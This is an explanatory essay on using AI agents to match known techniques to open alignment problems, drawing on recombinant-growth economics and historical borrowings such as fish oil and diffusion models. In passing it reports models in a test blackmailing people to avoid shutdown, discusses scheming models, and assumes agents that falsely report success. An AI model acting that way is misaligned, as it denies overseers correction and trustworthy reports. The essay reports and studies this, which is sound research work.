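# Can AI speed up alignment research by matching known techniques to open problems?

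## The proposal and the terms it uses

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. Research in general often advances when somebody takes a method that solved one problem and tries it on another. AI systems can now suggest and test more of these pairings of method and problem than any group of people could. One proposal for speeding up alignment research is to have AI systems do this for its open problems.

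In March 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked the mathematician Terence Tao how much the world would learn if somebody applied every known technique to every open problem. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, proposed a version of this idea for alignment in *Alignment Is Not Solved* (Leike, 2026). He noted that AI systems might lack research taste, the sense of which ideas deserve the effort. He suggested letting the models try many things anyway, filtering the findings, and having the models replicate the most interesting results many times.

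### What alignment researchers do

Today's chatbots and AI agents run on large language models. Developers train such a model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to behave as they want. Alignment researchers work on that further training, on testing the results, and on the theory behind both.

In a test scenario, some models acting on their own were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Researchers call this kind of behaviour agentic misalignment. Leike reports that Anthropic trained models against it by making example responses for the model to imitate, practice situations for reinforcement learning (training by reward), and artificial data for the component that assigns the rewards.

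Automated auditing is a way to measure a model's alignment. One AI model receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A separate model then reads the exchange and grades it. Leike considers this very imperfect but the best alignment metric so far.

People will increasingly have to supervise AI work that is too difficult for them to judge directly. Researchers in "scalable oversight" look for ways to do this, and many of their methods split a hard question into easier ones, let people judge those, and combine the answers. One theoretical question is how to combine answers that are only probabilities when an error in one makes errors in the others more likely. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, find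 no satisfactory answer in existing methods.

### The six-step loop

A technique is a reusable method, theorem, algorithm or experimental procedure that has already worked on some problem. Recombination means producing a new idea by joining existing ones, which includes applying a known technique to a problem it hasn't been used on before. *Scaling Up Search for Analogies Could Be Key to Innovation* (Spice, 2019) gives the familiar example of Wilbur Wright, who was twisting a cardboard box when he thought of balancing an airplane by warping its wings. Economists have built a theory of growth on recombination. The proposal turns recombination into a six-step routine.

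1. List the open problems. Mathematicians have a model for this in Thomas Bloom's database of the problems that Paul Erdős posed, which held 1,217 entries in July 2026. The University of Michigan's *A proposed public registry* (2026) describes a similar list for the sciences.
2. List the techniques. In mathematics much of this list already exists. Tao attributes AI's success there to mature theories and textbooks, in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).
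3. Choose which technique to try on which problem. This is matching. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *MIR*, turned part of it into a task for software: given a research problem, retrieve earlier work whose concepts could inspire a solution.
4. Translate the technique to the problem. Wright still had to work out how a pilot could twist a wing in flight.
5. Try it and check the result.
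6. Add what worked to the stock of techniques, so that later rounds can draw on it.

Some problems suit this loop better than others. The University of Michigan's *Scientific Challenge Atlas* separates questions whose answers are implicit in existing data and theory, questions that need a large computer search over a trusted model, and questions that nobody can settle without new measurements. It would leave out the last kind. Alignment has both problems it would include and problems it would leave out. Whether a proposed oversight method has a certain mathematical property is a matter of reasoning, but the data do not yet exist to show how a future model will act in circumstances that no existing model has faced.

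### One pairing, step by step

Bowkis and colleagues mention a pairing that can serve as an example, because it bears on the theoretical question about combining uncertain answers.

A developer wants to know whether its next model is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Ten research papers each give evidence that it is not, but they may all rest on one assumption, such as the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails. How confident should the developer be?

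The technique is the Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain statement and each arrow for the influence of one statement on another, with probabilities attached. It is already among the known techniques, since Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed it in 2020 for safety cases, the structured arguments engineers make to justify putting a system into use. Safety engineers and AI developers must both reach one judgement from many pieces of evidence that depend on each other, which suggests the match.

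Translation means deciding what each node represents. One node represents the claim "the model is scheming", ten represent the papers' results, and one represents the shared assumption, which has an arrow to every result.

Some invented figures show what the extra node does. Let the developer begin at even odds. Let a reassuring result have a probability of 0.8 if the model is not scheming and 0.4 if it is, so that each such result doubles the odds against scheming. If the ten papers are independent, the odds reach 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that in this case every paper comes out reassuring whatever the model is like. The probability of ten reassuring results is then

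- 0.8 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.286 if the model is not scheming, and
- 0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.200 if it is.

The odds against scheming are now only about 1.4 to 1, so the probability that the model is scheming is 41%. Both calculations use the same ten papers.

The next step is to test the method. Anyone can verify the arithmetic, but finding out whether such networks help people or AI agents reach better judgements requires cases with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of these cases: sets of correlated events on which an agent can make predictions, and research projects that finished after the agent's training data ends. A tester could compare assessments made with and without the network against what happened.

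If the network helps, the adapted version is added to the stock, ideally with a note on the conditions in which it worked. A record of failure is also useful because it keeps the next agent from repeating the attempt.

Even a clear success would not account for dependencies that nobody thought to draw in the network. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some dependencies are unknown and that the pattern can change suddenly when a model gains a new ability. The decisive test would be to release a model that might be scheming and see what it does, which no responsible developer can do.

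### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How far the loop can run without people depends mostly on the checking. Leike drew the basic distinction in 2024, and Bowkis and colleagues built on it.

A crisp task, such as proving a stated theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear success criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. The distinction is a matter of degree, and work that looks crisp often has fuzzy parts. For example, an agent that probes a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

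Fuzziness alone need not be an obstacle. Few people could write exact rules for whether a photograph contains a bus, yet they can tell at a glance. The serious difficulty is with hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks where human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers does not help much, because they tend to make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, without evidence for it. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

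The delay was tolerable in physics, but in alignment an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for a property they cannot measure directly. Tao described a harmless example to Patel. Some researchers estimated how often scientists read the papers they cite by counting how often a typing error in one reference list reappeared in another, a sign that an author had copied the reference without checking it. Proxies in alignment include tests of honesty and experiments on weaker, safer models, and somebody has to judge how much can be inferred from a good score about the model whose safety is in question.

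Researchers disagree about how much of the field this rules out. Leike says progress is already measurable in several areas, including automated auditing, and thinks that in others researchers could write a scoring guide and refine it until it became hard to cheat. He also concedes that once people no longer understand what their models do, the work will feel like hill-climbing (repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise its score) on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. The loop can therefore be used on a fair number of alignment problems now, and the doubt is greatest for problems that concern future, more capable systems.

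### What research agents can do in late 2026

An AI assistant answers requests. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) classifies an AI as an agent if it breaks a large objective into smaller ones and carries them out over a longer period, sometimes with several sub-agents dividing the work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had required a person to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote,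 and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for the outside evaluation organisation METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

In the loop, agents are strongest at turning a technique into working code and trying it. They also help match techniques to problems. In OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026), Tao values current models for their ability to tirelessly scan known methods and connect a problem to the right literature. In alignment, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that look for training methods to counter failures such as deception and sycophancy.

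### Three claims that need different evidence

Enthusiasts for the proposal tend to treat three claims as one: that AI can find useful pairings, that pairings make up much of research, and that more pairings would speed up alignment research in particular. Each could be true while the others are false. For example, AI might find many good pairings in mathematics but do little for alignment because nobody can tell which of its alignment results are right.

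Whether AI can find useful pairings of techniques and problems is the easiest question to test. The best evidence comes from sweeps, in which an AI system attempts every problem on a fixed list under a stated budget. The result is reported as a yield, the share of problems the system resolved, and the count must include failures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao complains of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He told Patel that the field needs standard sets of problems so it doesn't depend on companies that publish only their successes.

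*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes another test. It gives a model a research question and papers from before a cutoff date, then scores the model's proposal by whether it anticipates directions in papers published afterwards. The test takes little effort to run and is hard to dispute, but it measures agreement with what researchers went on to do. A proposal can score well by matching a later paper that was mistaken, and an excellent pairing of technique and problem gets no credit if nobody has pursued it.

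To find out how much of research consists of pairings, somebody would have to take a large sample of papers and count how many used an existing technique on a new problem and how many needed a new technique. Patel asked Tao almost exactly this question, and Tao replied that the data to answer it fully do not exist yet. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as new, since many papers use an old method with a small change. Tao added that mathematicians who meet a new problem first try the standard methods one by one. That supports the claim that recombination is common, but it also suggests that people have already tried many of the obvious pairings on the problems they care about. So even if recombination accounts for a large share of past work, that does not guarantee that many successful pairings remain untried.

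Machine reading of papers could supply some of the missing data. *Bridging AI and Science* (2024) extracts scientific problems and AI methods from a large body of publications and maps which methods have been applied to which problems. Such a map can show how unevenly a family of techniques has spread, but not, by itself, whether the pairings absent from it are neglected or hopeless.

The claim that matching speeds up alignment research needs evidence from that field, and counts of activity are not enough. OpenAI cautions that overall progress will probably not keep pace with its figures for code and experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Better evidence would be how long it takes, with and without large-scale matching, to settle questions that alignment researchers chose in advance, along with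 a later check on whether the answers held up.

Independent assessments of research speed are only beginning, and they cover AI development as a whole. METR's evaluators had extensive access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

The speed of alignment research also matters relative to the speed of capabilities research. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Carlsmith (2025) worries that fast, plentiful AI labour could make systems more capable while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans. Studies that measure how much AI tools speed up alignment research should therefore also measure how much the same tools speed up capabilities research.

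## How many combinations there are and what limits their use

The loop begins with a list of problems and a list of techniques. With 1,000 problems and 500 techniques, there are 500,000 possible pairings. The number grows much faster if a solution may need several ideas at once. A set of 266 ideas contains 35,245 pairs, but about 10⁸⁰ combinations of any size. That is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, as the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out. Nearly all such combinations are useless. Since the 1990s, economists have tried to work out how valuable a large supply of combinations is when someone has to search it for the useful ones.

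### Weitzman's model

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to get better ones. In his model, a researcher spends money trying to combine two existing ideas and sometimes gets a new one. His example was Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials as a light bulb filament before one worked.

The process runs in rounds.

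1. A stock of A ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 pairs. Each idea has A − 1 possible partners, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice.
2. Researchers test the pairs that nobody has tested yet, and a share s of them succeeds.
3. The successes join the stock and can themselves form pairs in the next round.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates this with 100 ideas and a success rate of 1%. If the number of successes is always rounded down, the stock develops like this:

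| Round | Ideas in stock | Untested pairs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

The number of combinations seems to grow at an ordinary rate for several rounds, then rises sharply. Suppose each test costs $1 million. The United States produced about $21 trillion of goods and services in 2020. Round 6 would take less than a tenth of that output, but round 7 would cost $153 trillion, about seven times that output.

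From that point on, the number of untested pairs has no effect on progress. If the research budget is R and a test costs c, researchers carry out R/c tests and get s × R/c new ideas. Weitzman therefore concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form". Growth can still be steady and exponential, because new ideas raise income, which pays for more tests.

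That result depends on s and c. If ideas get harder to combine as they become more complicated, growth can stop, and if they get easier to combine, growth can in principle become infinite. Weitzman worked out the conditions for each case, but we cannot tell from theory alone which one describes the world.

The number of combinations grows more slowly when researchers match techniques to problems. A new technique adds only as many pairs as there are open problems (1,000 in the example above), whereas a new idea in Weitzman's model can combine with every idea already in the stock. The budget limit still applies. AI agents can ease it by reducing the resources each attempt takes, which lowers c, or by choosing better pairs to attempt, which raises s.

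### Where prediction enters

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, wrote down a production function for ideas, a formula for how many new ideas a given amount of knowledge and labour yields. It has three parts:

- K = A^φ
- Z = 2^K
- ΔA = β × L^λ × (Z^θ − 1)/θ

A is again the world's stock of ideas, and K is the number of those ideas one researcher can draw on. The exponent φ lies between 0 and 1 and measures access to knowledge. With φ = 0.5, a researcher can draw on 10 ideas out of 100, but only 100 out of 10,000, so the accessible share shrinks as knowledge grows.

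Z is the number of combinations a researcher can form from K ideas, where each idea is either included or left out. ΔA is the number of new ideas all researchers find in a period. The exponent θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers turn possible combinations into discoveries. It reflects how many useful combinations exist and how hard they are to find. When θ is 0, the last factor in the formula becomes the natural logarithm of Z.

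L is the number of researchers, and β is a scale factor. The exponent λ, also between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers independently making the same discovery. With λ = 0.5, a hundred researchers achieve only as much as ten who never duplicate each other's work.

AI prediction can raise φ or θ. A search tool raises φ by predicting which existing knowledge a researcher will need. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of BenchSci, which helps drug researchers find suitable antibodies by extracting results from millions of papers. A discovery tool raises θ by predicting which combinations will be valuable. Their example is Atomwise, which predicts which molecules are worth testing as drugs. In the loop for alignment research, retrieving candidate techniques would raise φ, and choosing well among the pairings would raise θ.

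For example, if A = 100 and φ = 0.5, a researcher can draw on 10 ideas and form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The last factor in the formula is then 6.9 for θ = 0, 10 for θ = 0.1 and 62 for θ = 0.5. If better search tools raise φ to 0.6, the researcher can draw on about 16 ideas. This increases discoveries by 58% if θ is 0 and almost eightfold if θ is 0.5. Access to more techniques therefore helps researchers far more when they can tell which ones are promising.

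In the long run, however, Agrawal and colleagues expect θ to fall back to zero, because the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search method. Better prediction then speeds up discovery for a while before growth returns to its old rate, while better access raises growth permanently. The decline of θ is an assumption. Charles Jones notes in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) that its purpose is to prevent the explosive growth that the formula would otherwise produce for any fixed θ above zero. The assumption matters less for alignment than for long-run economic growth, because a developer that needs answers before releasing its next few models would benefit from even a temporary rise in θ.

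Duplication could be a bigger problem for AI agents than for people, since copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 agents contribute as much as 100 independent ones. A sweep avoids some of this duplication by assigning each pairing to one agent, but it doesn't help when all the agents make the same mistake in applying a technique to a new problem.

### How good the best of many trials is

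Weitzman's model counts successes, but ideas also differ in quality. The light bulb was valuable mainly because it was better than a candle, and much less because it added a second source of light. Similarly, a developer looking for a training method will mostly use the best one it finds. How much better does the best one get as the number of trials rises?

Jones treats ideas as recipes made from a list of ingredients, and each recipe's productivity as a random draw from a probability distribution. If F(x) is the chance that a recipe's productivity exceeds x, and M is the highest productivity among K recipes, Jones proves that K × F(M) approaches a fixed distribution with an average of 1 as K grows. So the chance that the next recipe beats the record is about 1/K, whatever distribution the productivities are drawn from. Similarly, after many days of measurements in an unchanging climate,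 today is about as likely as any other day to be the hottest.

The distribution does determine how much better the new record will be. Setting K × F(M) equal to 1 gives a typical value for the best recipe.

| Distribution of quality | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Exponential with rate 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 | 32 | 1,000 |

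With an exponential tail, F(x) = e^(−x), so M is the natural logarithm of K. The average best draw is higher by about 0.58, whether there are a thousand draws or a million. With a Pareto tail of exponent 2, F(x) = 1/x², so M is the square root of K, multiplied by a random factor that does not depend on K. Going from a thousand trials to a million therefore roughly doubles the result with the exponential tail and multiplies it by about 32 with the Pareto tail. If quality has a ceiling, as when a method is scored by the share of test cases it passes, more trials add almost nothing once a good method exists.

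Nobody knows which row describes alignment techniques. Jones offers indirect evidence for the economy as a whole. If ideas came from a Pareto distribution, each improvement would be large, and a constant number of valuable ideas a year would be enough for steady growth. With a thinner tail, improvements are small, so steady growth requires more of them each year. The yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which fits the thinner tail. But these counts also depend on patent law and on what universities reward, and an average over the whole economy may not hold for one young field.

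In Jones's model, growth can continue even with thin tails. N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number of draws. The quality of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, so it is proportional to N. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, productivity does too.

But somebody has to evaluate all these recipes. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* interprets the model as a two-stage process in which researchers sort through the possibilities without using any resources, then use resources only to develop the promising ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described his own work this way, saying that useless combinations hardly ever reached his conscious mind. If every evaluation used resources, the number of evaluations could not keep doubling and progress would slow down. AI agents use computing time on each attempt,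 so the result about the best of K draws applies to them, but the prediction of steady exponential growth does not.

Jones also assumes that the draws are independent. Suppose a million attempts by copies of one AI model give only as much variety as 10,000 independent ones. The best result then falls by a third with the exponential tail, from 13.8 to 9.2, and by 90% with the Pareto tail, from 1,000 to 100. Variety among the agents is therefore most valuable in fields where a few pairings are far better than the rest.

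### Would full automation narrow the search?

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) asks which combinations researchers would choose if AI did more of the work. It treats knowledge as a network in which unlike ideas lie far apart. Distant ideas are harder to combine, but successful combinations of them are more valuable. For example, doctors later adopted mathematical methods that astronomers had used to sharpen blurred images from the Hubble Space Telescope.

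In the basic version of the model, a firm chooses the distance d between the ideas it will try to combine. The attempt succeeds with probability e^(−bd/P), where P is the power of AI in research and b expresses how quickly the chances fall with distance. A success pays d^η, with η between 0 and 1. The expected payoff is highest at

- d* = ηP/b,

so the best distance is proportional to the power of AI. That power is given by

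- P = m^r × α^κ × (1 − α)^(1−κ),

where m is the productivity of the AI, α is the share of research tasks it performs, and r and κ are constants between 0 and 1. As α rises, the best distance increases until α equals κ and then decreases. At α = 1 it is zero. Bazzichi and colleagues conclude that fully automated research would undermine the creation of knowledge that it was supposed to accelerate.

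That conclusion follows from the last factor in the formula for P, (1 − α)^(1−κ), which is zero when α is 1. P is then zero for an AI of any ability. If κ is 0.6, the part of the formula that depends on α is 0.51 when AI does 60% of the tasks, 0.16 at 99% and 0.06 at 99.9%. If the AI became a hundred times as productive and r were 0.5, P would rise tenfold, and firms with 99.9% automation would choose greater distances than firms at the old peak. Yet automating the last 0.1% would still reduce the distance to zero, and it is hard to think of a research project that works like this.

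The result disappears with a small change to the formula, adding a term for what AI can achieve without people, so that P = m^r × [α^κ(1 − α)^(1−κ) + 0.2α]. At full automation, P is then 0.2 × m^r. The best distance is still shorter than at the peak, but it is positive and increases as the AI improves. The conclusion therefore depends on the actual size of the added term, which the model does not estimate.

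The reasons for including a penalty are more plausible than its exact form. Bazzichi and colleagues point out that AI may work best in well-explored areas with plenty of data, and that firms using similar tools may get similar suggestions. They cite research on drug development in which AI helped most with drugs of medium novelty. They also cite a materials science paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, but it is no longer usable as evidence because MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data. The organiser of a sweep can partly counteract both tendencies by deliberately including distant pairings in the list.

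In an extended version of the model that adds competition, AI also helps a firm's rivals, so a successful innovator keeps its monopoly for less time and has less reason to take risks. This has little bearing on alignment researchers, whose income rarely depends on temporary monopolies.

Some evidence points the other way. A study of US firms' patents from 2005 to 2023, described by NYU Stern, New York University's business school, found that AI allowed inventors to combine distant technologies that people had considered incompatible. This agrees with the rising part of the curve. But the inventors were people working with AI, so we can't tell from the study what would happen near full automation. A better test would compare the distances and success rates of pairings that AI agents choose with and without human guidance.

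### How much growth is recombination?

None of these models shows how much innovation consists of new combinations. Jones cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that half of US patents in the 1800s combined known technologies in a new way, and that more than three quarters have done so in recent decades. In *Innovation through Recombination* (2025), the economist Songyuan Teng tried to estimate how much new combinations contribute to growth, using an industry where the ingredients are visible.

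Most drugs are small molecules with a carbon backbone and several functional groups, which are clusters of atoms that largely determine how the drug acts in the body. Teng used software to identify the functional groups in 13,786 anti-allergic drugs from 310 firms, and found 1,044 different groups. Teng classed a drug as novel if it contained a group that no earlier drug had, as a combination if all its groups were known but the firm had never used them together, and as a refinement if the firm had used them together before.

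Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs were combinations and 13% were novel. The novel share fell from 20% to 8% over the period. These figures depend somewhat on the definition, because Teng's main count includes sets of groups that were new to the firm even if a competitor had already used them. Counting only sets new to the whole market lowers the share of combinations to 65%.

Some drugs matter more than others, so counting drugs does not measure growth. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, the average market value of novel ones was 63% higher than that of drugs that recombined a firm's own ingredients. Teng therefore built a model in which firms can search for new ingredients or recombine the ones they have, fitted it to the data, and then removed recombination. Without recombination inside firms, growth in the model was 30% lower. Without any recombination, including the use of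 ingredients that other firms had pioneered, growth was 80% lower at first and eventually fell to zero.

The 79% is a count, whereas the 30% and the 80% come from a model that measures growth by how fast new products displace old ones. The eventual fall to zero follows largely from Teng's assumption that ingredients new to the market become ever rarer as the stock grows. Still, the model shows how novelty can be important even when the share of combinations is high, because a new ingredient yields one product immediately and also makes later combinations possible.

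We cannot estimate Weitzman's s, the share of attempts that succeed, from Teng's data, because the database contains drugs that firms patented or disclosed and misses many early failures. It still gives an idea of how selective the firms were. The average drug had about five functional groups, and 1,044 groups allow some ten trillion sets of five. Many of those sets are chemically impossible, but firms must have ruled out nearly all the others without making them.

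Applying this method to alignment research would require an agreed list of ingredients. Chemists have standard definitions of functional groups and an algorithm that finds them. Alignment researchers would first have to decide, for example, whether two ways of training a model to be honest count as the same technique.

### A budget for 500,000 pairs

Suppose an organisation wants to match 500 techniques to 1,000 alignment problems, and an attempt at one pairing costs $300. Trying all 500,000 pairings costs $150 million. If an AI system first ranks them and agents try only the top 1%, the attempts cost $1.5 million. Ranking the pairings at 10 cents each adds only $50,000.

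How much the organisation loses by skipping the other 99% depends on the ranking. Suppose 500 of the pairings are useful and a decent ranking places 100 of those in the top 1%. Suppose too that the agents succeed with every useful pairing they try but wrongly report success on 2% of the useless ones, and that an expert needs a day to check each reported success. All these figures are invented.

| | All pairs | Random 1% | Best-ranked 1% |
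|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 500,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of attempts | $150 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Useful results | 500 | 5 | 100 |
| Cost of attempts per useful result | $300,000 | $300,000 | $15,000 |
| False successes | 9,990 | 100 | 98 |
| Days of expert checking | 10,490 | 105 | 198 |

The ranking reduces the resources needed for each useful result by a factor of twenty. In the best-ranked group, half of the reported successes that experts have to read are real, compared with about one in twenty when agents try everything. However, 400 useful pairings remain undiscovered, and these may include the distant ones that a ranking based on past research would place low.

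Ranking the combinations becomes unavoidable if a solution needs two techniques at once. Matching 124,750 pairs of techniques to 1,000 problems gives almost 125 million combinations, and trying them all would cost about $37 billion.

If cheaper computing cut the price of an attempt from $300 to $3, the organisation could try all 500,000 pairings for $1.5 million, but the checking would still take one expert 10,490 working days, or about 42 years. In mathematics, a program can reject false proofs when the agents write them in a formal language. An alignment result that depends on interpreting a model's behaviour needs an expert's judgement, and on a hard-to-supervise task even a full day of checking may not reveal an error.

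## How techniques moved between fields before AI

The economic models do not determine what share of attempted combinations succeed, so we look to the history of science. We can follow five borrowings from the original problem to the tests of the result: one from medicine, one from machine learning and three from alignment research.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In people with Raynaud's disease, cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed fish oil as a treatment without doing any medical research. He had found 25 articles on how dietary fish oil changes the blood, for instance by making it less viscous. Another 34 articles discussed how similar changes might help Raynaud patients, some of whom have abnormally viscous blood. Nobody had combined the two sets of findings in print to suggest that fish oil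 might help these patients.

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe the general pattern. If one literature shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C, then A may affect C. If neither literature cites the other and no article cites both, perhaps nobody has noticed the connection. Swanson and Smalheiser treated such a chain as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

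Swanson had personal reasons for choosing his subjects. He had Raynaud's disease, as the essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out, and migraines, the subject of his second example (a link to magnesium deficiency). He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, to help with the search. It takes the titles of articles on A and on C, discards about 5,000 uninformative words, and lists the words that both sets share. Someone who knows the subject well then has to decide which shared words point to a real connection. The two men described seven examples in ten years.

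Much of the success depended on a person choosing the topic. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that started from Raynaud's disease alone and ranked everything indirectly connected to it. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared connections.

The idea needed almost no adapting because fish oil capsules already existed. The first test came quickly. Swanson (1989) reported in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* that physicians at Albany Medical College had presented a controlled trial in April 1988. Neither his letter nor the trial's abstract attributes the trial to his article, so the physicians may have had the idea independently.

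*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from 31 to 47 minutes in the fish-oil group. Among patients with no underlying disease, the physicians could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease did not benefit.

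Swanson took this as support for his method, but the trial was small and later evidence is weaker. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) reviews 20 randomised trials of unconventional treatments for Raynaud's, including three on essential fatty acids, the group that includes fish oil's active ingredients. The reviewers found no significant effect of any nutritional supplement and judged most of the trials poor. So 23 years after Swanson noticed the connection, doctors still didn't know whether the treatment worked.

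According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, researchers who built on Swanson's method almost always tested their systems by trying to reproduce his earliest findings. A system can pass this test by rediscovering a link that may not help patients.

### Diffusion models and the physics of spreading ink

A generative model learns from a collection of images how to produce new ones like them. To do this, it must represent which images are probable. Almost any formula φ(x) becomes a probability distribution when divided by a constant Z, the total of φ over all possible images, but calculating Z is infeasible for images of realistic size. Formulas simple enough to avoid this problem describe real images badly.

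Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, found a solution in the physics of systems that have not settled into equilibrium. A drop of ink in water starts as a blob with a complicated shape and spreads until the water is a uniform pale blue. If this process is divided into small enough steps, the reverse process has the same mathematical form as the forward one. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein came to see the connection while working on generative models at Stanford and studying this branch of physics on the side, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art*.

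*Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the analogy to a 1997 physics paper by Christopher Jarzynski. In this analogy, the distribution of real images corresponds to a physical system's initial equilibrium state, and pure noise corresponds to its final one.

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues still had to adapt the idea they borrowed. Physicists and statisticians had used such gradual conversions to calculate quantities for distributions they had already defined. Sohl-Dickstein's team instead defined its model as the distribution produced at the end of the process, and trained a neural network to run the process backwards.

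1. Take a training image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε. After t steps the image is x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε, where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. With the usual settings, the original image has a weight of 28% after 500 steps and 0.6% after 1,000.
2. Give the network x_t and t, and train it to predict ε by reducing the squared error.
3. To create an image, start from pure noise and remove a little of the predicted noise at each step.

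In 2015 the results were poor. Sohl-Dickstein remembers squinting at a coloured blob and thinking it looked like a truck. The process was much slower and made worse images than generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

In 2019 Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his adviser published a method closely related to diffusion models, which Song had never heard of. He learned of the connection when Sohl-Dickstein wrote to him. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) used Song's ideas to redesign the 2015 model.

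One change that Ho and colleagues made shows how much results can depend on a detail. They scored models by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. On a standard set of small images, a network trained on the objective the theory prescribes scored 13.51. When they dropped the weights that the theory attaches to different noise levels, the score fell to 3.17, slightly better than a leading GAN's 3.26. By 2021, the diffusion models in Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* had surpassed GANs on larger and more varied images too.

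So the pairing took five years to give good results. A computer can calculate FID quickly, so testing was not the obstacle. An AI agent that tried the pairing once in 2015 and compared it with the best existing method would have recorded a failure.

Diffusion models also have a more complicated history than a single borrowing from physics. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces today's methods back to three older families of generative models, whose descendants turned out to be mathematically equivalent. Anyone counting successful pairings of techniques with problems would have to decide whether this was one success or several.

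### Debate and interactive proofs

Developers often train models on human judgements of their answers, but this stops working when people can't judge the answers. Complexity theorists have studied a similar situation since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing time questions a powerful prover whom it does not trust. Adi Shamir showed around 1990 that a verifier can use this method to settle any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists call this class of problems PSPACE.

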